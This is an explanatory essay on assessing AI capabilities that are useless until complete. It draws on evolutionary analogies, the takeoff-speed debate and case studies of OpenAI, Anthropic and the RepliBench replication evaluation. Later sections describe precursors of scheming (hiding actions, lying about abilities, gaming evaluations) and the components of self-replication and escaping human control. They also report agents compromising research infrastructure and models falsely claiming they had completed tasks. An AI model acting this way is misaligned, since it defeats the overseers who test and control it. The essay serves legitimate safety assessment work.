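# Assessing partly developed AI capabilities that have little use on their own

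## What a partly developed capability is

A partly developed capability is an artificial intelligence (AI) ability that has some of the parts it needs but does not yet work as a whole. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an article from about 2018 by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, gives the example of half a word processor, which "is not a useful precursor to a word processor". Programmers may work on the missing half for years, making progress every month, while future users see none of it. It is hard to judge how close an AI capability is to working for the same reason. Until it works, it has no sales and fails every pass-or-fail test, so an assessor cannot tell from either whether the work is a tenth done or nearly finished.

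The *target capability* is the complete ability whose arrival matters, such as carrying out a long task unaided. Its *components* are the smaller abilities it draws on. A *precursor* is a component whose appearance people take as a warning that the target capability is coming. A component's *standalone value* is how useful it is to a user before the other components exist.

AI Impacts mentioned the word processor while reviewing arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, would arrive in a sudden jump. The example was one guess at what a believer in the jump might have in mind, not support for the group's own view. AI Impacts thought such a jump unlikely, because people have normally made some progress towards an important benefit by other means before a new technology provides it. But even when other means already provide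 some of the benefit, a particular new way of providing it can be worthless until it works.

The example is also less clear than it looks, because "half a word processor" can mean two things. A word processor with half of its features is a plain text editor, which plenty of people use, but one missing half of the code that every feature relies on does not start.

### Three kinds of intermediate stage

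Some intermediate stages of a capability serve the same purpose as the finished one, but less well. Early machine translation produced clumsy sentences, but readers could still use it to find out whether a foreign letter was a bill or an invitation, and every gain in accuracy made it a little more useful. Users notice progress of this kind as it happens, so an assessor can mostly rely on what they notice.

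Other stages are useful for a different purpose from the finished capability. Builders can keep their tools in a half-built house before anyone can live in it. Long before any language model could hold a conversation, engineers used language models in speech recognition programs to help choose between phrases that sound alike. An assessor could have looked at sales of those programs, but sales depended on the quality of dictation and were a poor guide to how close the models were to holding a conversation.

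Partly developed capabilities are hardest to assess when they are useless until complete. Suppose an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools instead of only answering questions) has to move a company's records to a new database with nobody checking its work. If it gets nine steps right but corrupts the records at the tenth, the company is no better off than if the agent had never started, and quite possibly worse off.

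Which description fits a given stage depends on what people can supply themselves. Route-finding is a component of the self-driving car, and as AI Impacts points out, human drivers have long used computers for it. The database agent also becomes somewhat useful if a clerk inspects each step. People can't use every component this way, since a computer may react faster than any person, but a driver who is still steering gains nothing from that speed. Whether a capability is useless until complete therefore always depends on the people and tools available, and an assessor who forgets this will judge a component worthless when it only needs a person or tool to work with.

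### Mivart's objection and Darwin's replies

The difficulty is much older than AI. According to Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection, individuals that happen to vary in some favourable way leave more offspring, and small favourable variations add up over many generations. Each small step therefore has to be useful as soon as it appears. The English biologist St. George Mivart objected to this account. *'On the Genesis of Species', by St George Jackson Mivart (1871)*, from St John's College, Cambridge, describes him as an early supporter of natural selection who grew hostile to it while trying to reconcile it with Catholic teaching, but who engaged seriously with its details. Mivart accepted that selection could preserve and enlarge a structure that was already useful, but denied that it could explain the first stages, when the structure was too slight to be of any use. One of his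 cases was baleen, the fringed plates in a whale's mouth that strain small prey from the water. He asked how the plates could first reach a useful size, or in his words, "how to obtain the beginning of such useful development?"

In *Origin of Species*, Darwin quoted that question and gave two kinds of answer. One was that the early stages were useful to a lesser degree. His fullest example is the eye. The simplest organ he would call an eye is a nerve surrounded by pigment under translucent skin. It has no lens and can only distinguish light from dark. In certain starfish, a small hollow in the pigment holds clear jelly with a curved surface, which concentrates the light without forming an image. If the end of the nerve is at the right distance behind such a surface, an image forms. At every stage the animal sees somewhat better than before.

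To address the whale's baleen, Darwin compared the beaks of ducks and geese. The shoveller duck sifts water through a comb of 188 thin plates on each side of its upper beak. The common duck has about fifty coarser plates and also sifts with them. The common goose has about twenty-seven, which are coarser still, and uses them to tear grass rather than to sift. Darwin claimed only that a path of small, useful steps was not incredible, not that the ancestors of whales had beaks like these. The series also illustrates his other answer, because the purpose changes along the way from cropping grass to straining water.

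The other answer was that the early stage had a different function. Darwin's example was the swim bladder, which keeps a fish afloat and which he thought had turned into the lung. The comparison of editions at Darwin Online shows that the passage was already in the 1859 text, twelve years before Mivart's book. Biologists now generally think that lungs came first and the swim bladder evolved from them, which reverses the example but doesn't undermine the principle. Stalked barnacles are a less famous but perhaps more instructive example. They have two small folds of skin that hold their eggs in place and also help them breathe very slightly. In barnacles that sit directly on rock, the corresponding folds are large and serve as gills. The folds helped with breathing from early on, but so little that nobody would have thought it worth measuring. Darwin remarked that if the stalked barnacles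 had died out, no one would have guessed what the gills once were.

Change of function lacked a satisfactory name for another century. In *Exaptation*, the palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982) kept the word *adaptation* for a feature that natural selection built for its current role. An *exaptation* is a feature that is useful now but that selection did not build for its current role. It may have had a different use before, or it may have been a side effect of something else, with no use at all. Feathers are their best-known example. On a common account, which they used without vouching for it, feathers first kept small dinosaurs warm, then larger feathers on the arms helped to catch insects, and only after that did feathers serve for flight. This answers the objection that they phrase as "what good is 5% of a wing", because an early wing that was useless for flight could still be useful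 for something else. They add that a feature rarely suits its new role perfectly, so a period of ordinary adaptation to that role usually follows.

Gould and Vrba objected to the older term, "preadaptation", because it suggests that early feathers were meant for flight. Only someone who already knows about birds can identify a running dinosaur's feathers as the beginning of a wing. Similarly, an AI assessor who calls a component a "precursor" before the target capability exists is making a forecast that may be wrong.

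### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Judging how far the biology applies to language models requires knowing roughly how developers train them. A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers start with random parameters and feed in enormous amounts of text. At each step, a program computes an error, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is about 2.3 if that probability was one tenth and about 0.7 if it was one half. The program then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a great many repetitions, developers usually train the model further on sample answers to instructions and on tasks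 where a person or a program scores the result.

The comparison with evolution holds rather well within this procedure. Each adjustment depends only on the present error or score, so the procedure does not favor a half-formed ability for the value it will have once some other part exists. If such an ability grows during training, either it already reduces the error a little or it comes along with something that does. These are roughly the possibilities that Darwin, Gould and Vrba described.

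The comparison with evolution fails for the people who run the procedure, because they have foresight and evolution does not. Some biologists had explained repeated stretches of DNA by the flexibility they would give to later evolution. Gould and Vrba reply that a future use cannot be the cause of a thing's existence now. In a laboratory, an expected future use very often is the cause. Developers can fund a component for many years because of what it will do later, build the other components separately, and put them together in an afternoon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, is quoted in the wiki article *Missing gear for intelligence* as saying that evolution cannot literally have a "missing gear", because it never produces an otherwise finished machine that stands idle for want of one part. Engineers routinely produce such machines. Darwin wrote that his theory would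 break down if anyone showed an organ that small successive modifications could not have formed, so a stage that is useless until complete would have been a problem for him. In AI development such a stage is an ordinary possibility, and it is one reason why usefulness can cross a threshold while the components improve smoothly.

Still, researchers can choose a measure deliberately and fail to foresee what it will produce. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 cases in which programs that breed and select digital organisms surprised the researchers who ran them. Usually in engineering, a researcher writes a scoring rule, such as how far a simulated robot walks before it falls, and the program breeds from the best scorers. In one group of cases, the rule rewarded something other than what the researcher had in mind. The editors chose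 these anecdotes for their interest, so they show that this can happen but not how often. We therefore need to distinguish a *designed capability*, which developers set out to produce and train for, from a *by-product capability*, which appears although training was aimed at something else.

### Benchmarks, harnesses and elicitation

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites a benchmark of three-digit addition from the early years of large language models. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The results from the two smaller models gave little reason to expect the third.

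On its own, a language model only produces text. To edit a file or search the web, it needs a *harness*, software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. When the model writes out a command, the harness runs it and returns the result as more text. The harness may also keep notes from earlier steps. A score on such a test therefore reflects both the model and the harness. A harness can also supply a component the model lacks, as the clerk does for the database agent. For example, a model that fails a long task for lack of memory may pass it without further training once it has a file to write notes in.

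*Elicitation* is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools or further training. It matters because a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not bring it out. A high score on a sound test is much easier to interpret. This distinction matters for the addition results and others like them, because Krakauer and colleagues report an argument that many seemingly new abilities of larger models come from better use of the examples in a prompt and from training in following instructions. If that is right, some abilities that seem to appear suddenly have instead become easier for testers to elicit.

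### Two senses of "emergence"

Researchers often call abilities like three-digit addition "emergent", a word that has caused much confusion. Krakauer and colleagues find two main uses of it in writing about language models. In one, emergence means *abrupt* appearance. They trace this use to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and others, which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Researchers dispute how abrupt the jumps are, since some become gradual slopes under a finer scoring rule. In the other use, emergence means *unplanned* appearance, where the model can do something, such as reason by analogy, that nobody explicitly trained it to do.

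Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, find neither use satisfactory. In their stricter sense, emergence requires a reorganisation inside the system that allows a new, shorter description to predict what the system will do. For example, engineers can use bulk properties such as mass and pressure to calculate how water flows, without tracking individual molecules. The reorganisation need not be sudden. Test scores alone cannot show emergence in a language model, because researchers would have to look inside and find the simpler structure at work. One candidate is a model trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found what seemed to be an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues consider even this evidence incomplete. Another study took the representation to be a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak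 evidence that the model depended on it to predict moves.

Their standard also excludes a word processor that works only when complete. Its performance leaps when a programmer adds the last loop, but that leap does not make it emergent, because the program was simply unfinished before.

Assessors usually don't need the strict sense, and usually can't establish that it applies. The two looser senses need separate words because either can occur without the other. A company may deliberately train a model for arithmetic and see its score rise suddenly, while another model may slowly learn a language that nobody meant to teach it. It is sensible to use *emergence* for the appearance, often abrupt, of an ability that smaller or earlier models lacked, and *by-product capability* when the point is that nobody aimed for the ability. Abruptness affects how much warning an assessor gets, and intent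 affects where to look for that warning, since developers working towards a capability tend to leave evidence of it in what they publish, whom they hire and what they train on.

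## Finding out whether a capability was designed or is a by-product

An assessor should first ask whether anyone is trying to produce the capability, because this determines what evidence exists. A company that sets out to build a capability usually writes down the goal, sets a budget, collects training data and tests for progress. A by-product capability has no such records, and it may go unnoticed until someone finds it by accident or looks for it.

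Whether a capability was designed also affects how to interpret poor or missing results. If a company has spent two years on an ability and still reports poor scores, the ability is probably weak. If nobody has tried to develop it, there may be no scores, and their absence isn't evidence of how strong the ability is. The first score may also be too low, since nobody has yet had a reason to put effort into elicitation.

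### Sorting a real case

Five questions are enough to sort most cases:

1. Did the developer name the ability as a goal before it appeared? A claim made afterwards counts for much less.
2. Did the training include tasks or examples chosen for this ability, so that success at them changed the model's parameters?
3. Did anyone set aside money, staff or computing time for it in particular?
4. Did developers already have a test for it, and did they use the results to decide what to train next? Safety teams also test for abilities they hope never to see, so the existence of a test proves little.
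5. Did the ability improve alone or along with many others? If it rose alone, somebody probably worked on it.

Outsiders can often answer the first and last of these questions from public documents, but they usually have to take the developer's word about the training data.

Most capabilities are partly designed and partly by-products. Developers usually aim at a broad ability, such as programming, and narrower abilities within it improve whether or not anyone intended it. A company can also design every component and still be surprised by what the components do together.

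Whether a capability is designed or a by-product can also change from one model to the next. Suppose a model trained on web pages happens to pick up some Welsh. The company notices that customers are using it, buys Welsh books and trains the next model on them. Welsh was a by-product in the first model but is a designed capability in the second. Gould and Vrba similarly expected a feature with a new role to go through a period of ordinary adaptation. It therefore makes sense to classify each component separately and to record the model and date.

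### Christiano's argument from selection

Whether developers aim at an ability may also affect how suddenly it arrives. This idea is central to *Takeoff speeds* (2018), in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected AI to go from modest to overwhelming economic importance in a "slow takeoff". He meant that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. This is slow only compared with the view he opposed, in which one project leaps ahead of a world that AI has barely changed. His main reason was that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished version, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would already transform the economy.

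Chimpanzees are an obvious difficulty for this view. Their brains are much like ours, but they have almost no technology, while humans have come to dominate the planet within a few million years of the two lines separating. If AI develops the same way, an AI at the chimpanzee stage will be almost useless, but a slight improvement will make it enormously powerful.

Christiano's reply goes in steps:

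- Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or building up culture. It selected them for leaving offspring, and those skills contribute little to a chimpanzee's chances of doing so.
- Chimpanzees may therefore be far worse at technology than a brain like theirs could be. There may be simple changes that would make them much better at it, which evolution had no reason to make.
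- What evolution selects for can shift quickly when a species or its surroundings change. Once our ancestors began to benefit from these skills, the skills could improve very fast.
- AI developers select for usefulness from the start. An AI of intermediate ability will therefore be about as useful as its builders can make it, which no chimpanzee ever was, and usefulness should grow fairly steadily.

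He also expected developers to pay for an especially valuable ability early, accepting a slow or expensive system to get it.

Christiano says that evolution produces gradual change on the one measure it selects for and sometimes very fast change on others, and that human technology behaves the same way. His argument is therefore a reason to expect useful intermediate stages in a designed capability, but not in a by-product. An assessor who wants to rely on it has to know which of the two they are assessing.

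### What Ngo and Yudkowsky dispute

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI researcher Richard Ngo concluded that the argument depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. The second is that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. He gave the first a 50% chance of being true and the second a 30% chance, but warned that both were hard to state precisely.

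Ngo's doubt about the first is that culture may not be useful until a species is already good at other things. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill survives for about 1/(1 − *p*) rounds of copying. That is 10 rounds at 90% accuracy and 20 at 95%, so a small gain in memory or attention doubles how long a skill lasts. If this is why chimpanzees lack culture, the threshold is in how useful culture is, and selecting for usefulness would not remove it. A commenter on Ngo's essay objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can keep alive might still rise gradually. Ngo agreed that this was a good point. He had given only a 40% probability to the main explanation being that culture was not useful enough, 45% to evolution not having selected for it directly, and 15% to its being too complex for other species to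 acquire.

Ngo's doubt about the second claim has more bearing on language models. Researchers do overlook good ideas for long periods, as they did when the field dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. They also now leave most of the detailed design of their systems to a training procedure, which optimizes a score that may differ from what the developers want. Ngo calls the result "capabilities misspecification". He thinks developers might well reach AGI by training on whatever is easiest to measure and hoping that the skills carry over to other work, as they did with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

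This objection seems largely right about the first stage of training. A model learning to predict the next token isn't rewarded for being useful, and in this respect it is much like the chimpanzee. Christiano's premise fits the later stages better, when people or programs score the model's work, and it also fits the choice of which models to develop further. He accepted that the training of a single system often shifts abruptly from ignoring a skill to favoring it, and denied only that this happens across the whole field at once.

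Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, defended Christiano in the same comments. A physicist who needs abstract algebra for a new project may learn it very quickly because she has practised related mathematics for years. Her algebra improves suddenly while her physics improves steadily, but this doesn't mean she was bad at learning algebra before, since she had not been trying. Shah thought that evolution likewise was not selecting for culture, and that even developers no cleverer than evolution would make steady progress if they kept judging their systems by usefulness. Ngo answered that culture does eventually help a species to reproduce, so one could equally say that evolution was selecting for the right thing and doing it badly. Shah's description is easier for an assessor to use, because an assessor can often find out what a developer rewards but would find it very hard to measure how good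 a search process is at finding things it has not found yet.

In a written exchange, Yudkowsky objects to a different step, the assumption that having nearly all of a technology gives nearly all of its effect (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but less than 10% of the human effect on the world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, added few new ideas to earlier AI but still broke the trend in playing strength. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, but grows if it is 1.001 times the size.

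He also draws a different lesson from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, yet the same brains could also design nuclear power plants. He grants that progress should look somewhat different when developers deliberately aim for general ability, but he thinks the human case still proves that a modest change to a mind can open up many fields at once, whatever the change was selected for. He also complains that Christiano never describes the progress curve he expects instead.

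Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that evolution never selected for nuclear engineering. Christiano concludes that chimpanzees tell us little about AI, while Yudkowsky concludes that large, easy jumps in generality exist and that AI developers may run into one. These conclusions are compatible, because a company could make steady progress in the usefulness it is aiming for and still get a whole group of by-products from a single improvement. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

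### The Lenski experiment

None of these writers could rerun the evolution of chimpanzees with different rewards, but Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, did something similar with digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves. The organisms compete for processing time, and copying errors make their descendants vary. Each population started with 3,600 identical organisms, each 50 instructions long, that could only copy themselves. An organism that evolved to perform a logical operation on strings of 32 binary digits received extra processing time and so reproduced faster.

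The researchers were mainly interested in an operation called EQU, which compares two strings and produces a 1 wherever their digits match and a 0 wherever they differ. Only one of the 26 available instructions was itself a logical operation, and an organism had to use it at least five times, in the right arrangement with other instructions, to perform EQU. Eight simpler operations needed fewer uses of that instruction. Performing one of the easiest doubled an organism's allowance of processing time, the hardest of the eight multiplied it by 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. An answer with even one wrong digit earned nothing, so an organism that could only partly perform EQU got none of the reward for it.

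The researchers then varied which of the simpler operations earned a reward, and always kept the reward for EQU.

| Simpler operations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All but one or two | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| None | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row tried an average of about 21.5 million different genomes each, against 12.2 million where all eight operations earned a reward, so a lack of attempts does not explain their failure. The difference between 0 successes in 50 and 23 in 50 is also far too large to be due to chance. It does not prove that EQU was impossible without the simpler rewards, because a true success rate of 6% would still produce zero successes in 50 about one time in twenty.

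EQU carried the largest reward in every version, but that was not enough when none of the steps leading to it were rewarded. So once an assessor has established that a company is aiming at a capability, it is worth asking whether the company's training rewards any of the intermediate steps.

The experiment also gives a reason not to rely on a single precursor. Populations could still evolve EQU without a reward for any one or two of the simpler operations, and each of the eight was missing from the immediate parent of at least one organism that first performed EQU. The researchers did not try removing three, four or five of the rewards, so we can't tell how few would have been enough.

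The researchers traced one successful population mutation by mutation. A single mutation produced EQU, although EQU depended on 35 of the organism's 60 instructions. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler operations. The mutation just before it had destroyed one of the simplest operations and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that earlier mutation, EQU disappeared.

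This only partly supports Christiano. Rewarding the components made the target reachable, as his emphasis on selection would suggest, but progress was not smooth even on the measure that the program rewarded. The organism gained an operation worth a factor of 32 and lost one worth a factor of 4 in the same step. The jump was partly a result of the researchers' decision to give no credit for a nearly correct answer.

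These organisms started with nothing but the ability to copy themselves, whereas a language model has already learned many component skills from ordinary text by the time a developer rewards it for finishing a long task. Rewarding only the final result may therefore work for a language model even though it failed for the organisms.

### OpenAI's research intern, a declared goal

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a livestream that the company expected to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. Bellan (2025) reported the remark at the time in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, along with the more ambitious goal in the title. This is a very clear case of a designed capability, because OpenAI stated the goal and a deadline almost a year before the result.

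*Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published on 6 September 2026, says that the company has reached its goal of building an intern "according to our measurements". OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. No outside body set or marked the test, and OpenAI calls its own measurement efforts preliminary.

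The published figures mostly measure use. By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices. Across the research organisation, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every working day of human labour. Success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks are much shorter than the few days in the definition. OpenAI's agents may be much more useful than they were in January, but these figures leave it unclear how often the agents finish a task of several days.

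These figures are also relevant to the chimpanzee argument. OpenAI does not claim to have an automated researcher yet and says it is aiming for one by March 2028, but its staff already make heavy use of the incomplete version, as Christiano predicted for an ability that developers select for. In a footnote to his essay, Ngo had suggested that this could happen because people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, whereas an animal has to manage everything itself. However, heavy use does not establish how valuable the system is. OpenAI itself says that the overall pace of research probably won't keep up with these measures, because other steps become bottlenecks. The figures do not refute Yudkowsky either, since he allowed in the 2021 exchange that companies might make money from weaker systems shortly before a decisive one arrives.

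OpenAI's staff report that agents are especially good at solving problems with the company's internal research systems, and one team has stopped holding the sessions where it used to help researchers with these problems. The agents may have been trained for this, or the ability may have come with general programming skill. OpenAI presents this as an anecdote about how the agents are used and does not say which explanation is correct.

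A developer can also postpone a declared goal. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents compromised research infrastructure in July. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown the same weekend the research figures came out. An assessor who forecasts from a declared goal has to keep checking that the developer is still pursuing it at the same speed.

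### The cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as a general-purpose language model. Its testers found that it could discover unknown security flaws in widely used software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system or take control of it. It produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

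In Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities, and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They add that the same improvements make the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. This is plausible, since understanding exactly why a piece of code fails helps a programmer make it fail on purpose.

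The word "explicitly" limits the claim, which could still be true if the training text included articles about security or if some training tasks had the model repair faulty code. A news item from DeepLearning.AI, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, went further and said that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks. Carlini and colleagues do not say that in their account of the skills' origin. An assessor should therefore record only that Anthropic says it did not aim for the skills, not that it left out everything that might teach them.

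Some indirect evidence supports Anthropic's account. Anthropic's system card, the document that describes the model and its safety tests, reports a striking leap on many benchmarks, so the model's cyber skills improved along with other abilities. This pattern would be expected if the cyber skills were a by-product, but it would also appear if the company had trained hard for everything at once. The UK's AI Security Institute also found a step up in cyber skills, but it tested what the model could do, not how it had learned to do it.

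Anthropic also compares its models on an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to its figures, quoted in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend. That puts it roughly five months ahead of the trend, a modest jump compared with the change in exploits. We would expect this difference from Christiano's argument that the abilities developers select for improve gradually, while sudden changes happen elsewhere. The comparison is only suggestive, because an index averages over many tests, while an exploit either works or doesn't, and a pass-or-fail count can jump when the underlying skill has grown only moderately.

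Judged by the five questions, exploit-writing in Mythos Preview looks mainly like a by-product of a designed skill at programming. The answer about testing fits less well, because Anthropic was already running its models regularly against about a thousand open-source software projects and grading the worst crash that each could cause. It had this test because the danger was well known, and the jump in exploit-writing might have been much harder to notice without it.

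The answer may differ for later models. Anthropic now knows the skill exists and has started a programme, Project Glasswing, to use it to defend important software. If the company begins training for that work, the same skill in a later Claude model will be a designed capability.

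## Breaking a capability into parts that can be tested

A pass-or-fail test of the target capability gives the same failing result for a model that lacks one component as for a model that lacks all of them. To tell the two apart, an assessor has to identify the components and then test them.

### Working backwards from the outcome

Safety engineers build fault trees by starting from an accident, such as a boiler explosion, and working backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An assessor can likewise start from a successful outcome and work backwards to the combinations of abilities that could produce it.

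The assessor first describes the outcome precisely enough for people to agree on whether it has happened. For example, "A model receives a research question and returns a paper whose main result holds up when other researchers check it" is much better than "AI that does science", which is too vague. The assessor then lists what the outcome requires, breaks down each requirement in the same way, and stops at abilities small enough to test. Some requirements have to be met together, while others are alternatives. For a study in social science, the resulting tree of requirements might look like this.

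A sound paper requires *all* of the following:

- designing a study that could answer the question
- getting the data, through *any one* of these:
  - finding an existing dataset
  - running an online survey
  - asking a research assistant to collect it
- analysing the data
- catching serious mistakes, through *either* of these:
  - the model's own checks
  - a human reviewer
- writing up the result

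This tree has 3 × 2 = 6 routes. Design, analysis and writing are on all six, so they are necessary. Finding an existing dataset is on only two, so a model that is very bad at this might still produce a sound paper by running a survey. An assessor can conclude that a model can't yet do the whole task if it fails at a necessary part, but learns little from its failure at one of several alternatives until it has failed at the others too.

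The assessor should also mark what a person or a tool could supply. The research assistant and the reviewer are people. If the target is a study that a model runs unaided, neither is available, so only two routes remain and the model must be able to check its own work. All six routes remain available in a university department that already has assistants and reviewers, so the assessor may need two trees for the same model, one for each setting.

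How finely to divide the work is a matter of judgement. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests AI agents on a narrower job, replicating published claims from the social and behavioural sciences, where somebody else has already chosen the question. The benchmark does not supply the new data the agent needs. It has 39 cases, splits the work into three stages, and contains 3,128 points at which a grader can give credit, or about 80 per case. This detail lets researchers see where an agent goes wrong, but an agent could earn credit at most of the points in a case and still ruin the replication with a single bad choice.

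Any such tree describes how its author thinks the job gets done. If someone later finds a route the author missed, a component that seemed necessary becomes one option among several. In the example, a model might answer some questions by simulation, without collecting data. It therefore helps to write beside each claim what would overturn it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this in a trial safety case for a coding agent. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. In this one, each step comes with a statement of what it depends on, the evidence is at the ends of the branches, and entries called "defeaters" record what could undo a claim.

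A safety case often uses the tree for the opposite purpose, to argue that a model cannot do something. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, starts with the claim that a model has no cyber capabilities that pose unacceptable risks. It then covers the ways an attack might happen, the *proxy tasks* (simpler or safer substitutes for real tasks), and finally the test conditions and results.

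### Precursors arranged in zones

Breaking a capability into parts also offers a way to decide when a developer should report what it has found. Pistillo and Stix (2024) point out in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that outsiders often learn about a new model's abilities only when the company releases it, or later. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the system card that August. Pistillo and Stix, who work at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, want developers to report precursor capabilities before release, as soon as internal tests detect them.

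They define a precursor as a "but for" skill, a simpler skill without which a certain action is impossible. The idea comes from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs to be able to pick locks. Picking locks takes skill with tools and knowledge of how locks work, and those in turn require being able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools.

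Pistillo and Stix then arrange the precursors in zones according to how close each one is to a *red line*, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their AI example is scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the farthest zones, the system has abilities such as reasoning about itself and recognising that others can affect it. Closer in, it can work out that it is less likely to reach its goals if someone discovers them. Closer still, it can hide what it is doing and lie about its abilities, first under weak and later under strong oversight. At the red line, it can game its evaluations without anyone noticing. They offer this as an illustration, not a complete list.

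As a model enters each zone, the developer would inform a government AI safety institute. Most of these institutes cannot punish companies, so Pistillo and Stix expect companies to speak to them fairly freely. The EU's AI Office can, so they suggest a firewall between its testers and its enforcers. An institute would protect the information more tightly the closer the precursor was to the red line, and would classify it if necessary, because news of a near-dangerous ability could interest hostile states or push rival companies to hurry. Institutes in different countries would also warn one another.

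Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) builds on this idea by suggesting the same precursors as triggers for companies' safety commitments. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that standards bodies agree on the list of precursors and update it regularly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) similarly argues for telling regulators when systems are approaching dangerous capabilities.

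A shared list would be an improvement, since companies that pick their own precursors pick different ones. But "but for" is a demanding standard, because it requires that the theft be impossible without the skill. The thief example does not meet it, since a thief who can't pick locks can bribe a guard or use explosives. Pistillo and Stix themselves write that a thief with locksmithing skills is "more effective" than one without, which is a much weaker claim. The absence of a merely helpful skill is not very reassuring, because the theft could still happen without it.

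Some parts of the scheming example are more clearly necessary. By definition, a system can't reason about undermining other people's oversight unless it can reason about other people affecting it. It is less obvious that a system has to reason about concealment in order to conceal something, since a moth can be well hidden on tree bark without reasoning about birds.

A good precursor should be necessary for the target capability and uncommon among systems that are nowhere near it. A skill that meets only the first condition can be a poor warning. One of the early abilities in the scheming example is achieving goals, which any working AI agent can do. An institute that received a report each time a model showed this ability would hear about practically every new model.

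### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) fully breaks down one dangerous capability, autonomous replication, in which an AI agent makes working copies of itself across the internet without human help. The institute used a modified fault tree to identify four components. The agent has to obtain its own parameters, usually called its *weights*, from the computers where its developer keeps them. It also has to acquire money or computing power, set up a running copy on new machines, and keep that copy running and out of human control for a long time.

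The institute further divided these components into 20 evaluations made up of 65 tasks (the caption to its diagram gives 86). It ran them in a sealed-off environment and simulated outside services where it could.

None of the seven models in the original tests could perform every component. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of 9. With ten independent attempts, a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time has an even chance of succeeding at least once. These scores therefore show what a model can sometimes do, which may be the right thing to measure for a dangerous capability, but they don't show how reliably the model can do it.

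The models did well wherever they had a clearly defined interface, such as a cloud computing provider's website. They failed completely at a bank-style identity check, and they struggled with more realistic protections around the weights and with setting up copies that would last. Not every failure came from a lack of ability. Some models claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, and others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. An assessor who records a refusal as a missing component will underestimate the model.

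The identity check shows why the "or" branches matter. The institute concluded that an agent would have trouble using ordinary banks without human help, but the same models handled cryptocurrency well, so an agent that fails the check still has other ways to get money. Similarly, if a developer has published a model's weights, the agent can obtain them without breaching anyone's security.

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results over time for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models were strongest at obtaining money and computing power, which come early in the process, and weaker at setting up copies and keeping them running. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where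 an agent would have to complete several steps in a row without being noticed. The tasks were also simpler than the real ones. The institute has not listed newer RepliBench results in its posts, so the published figures are now more than a year behind current models.

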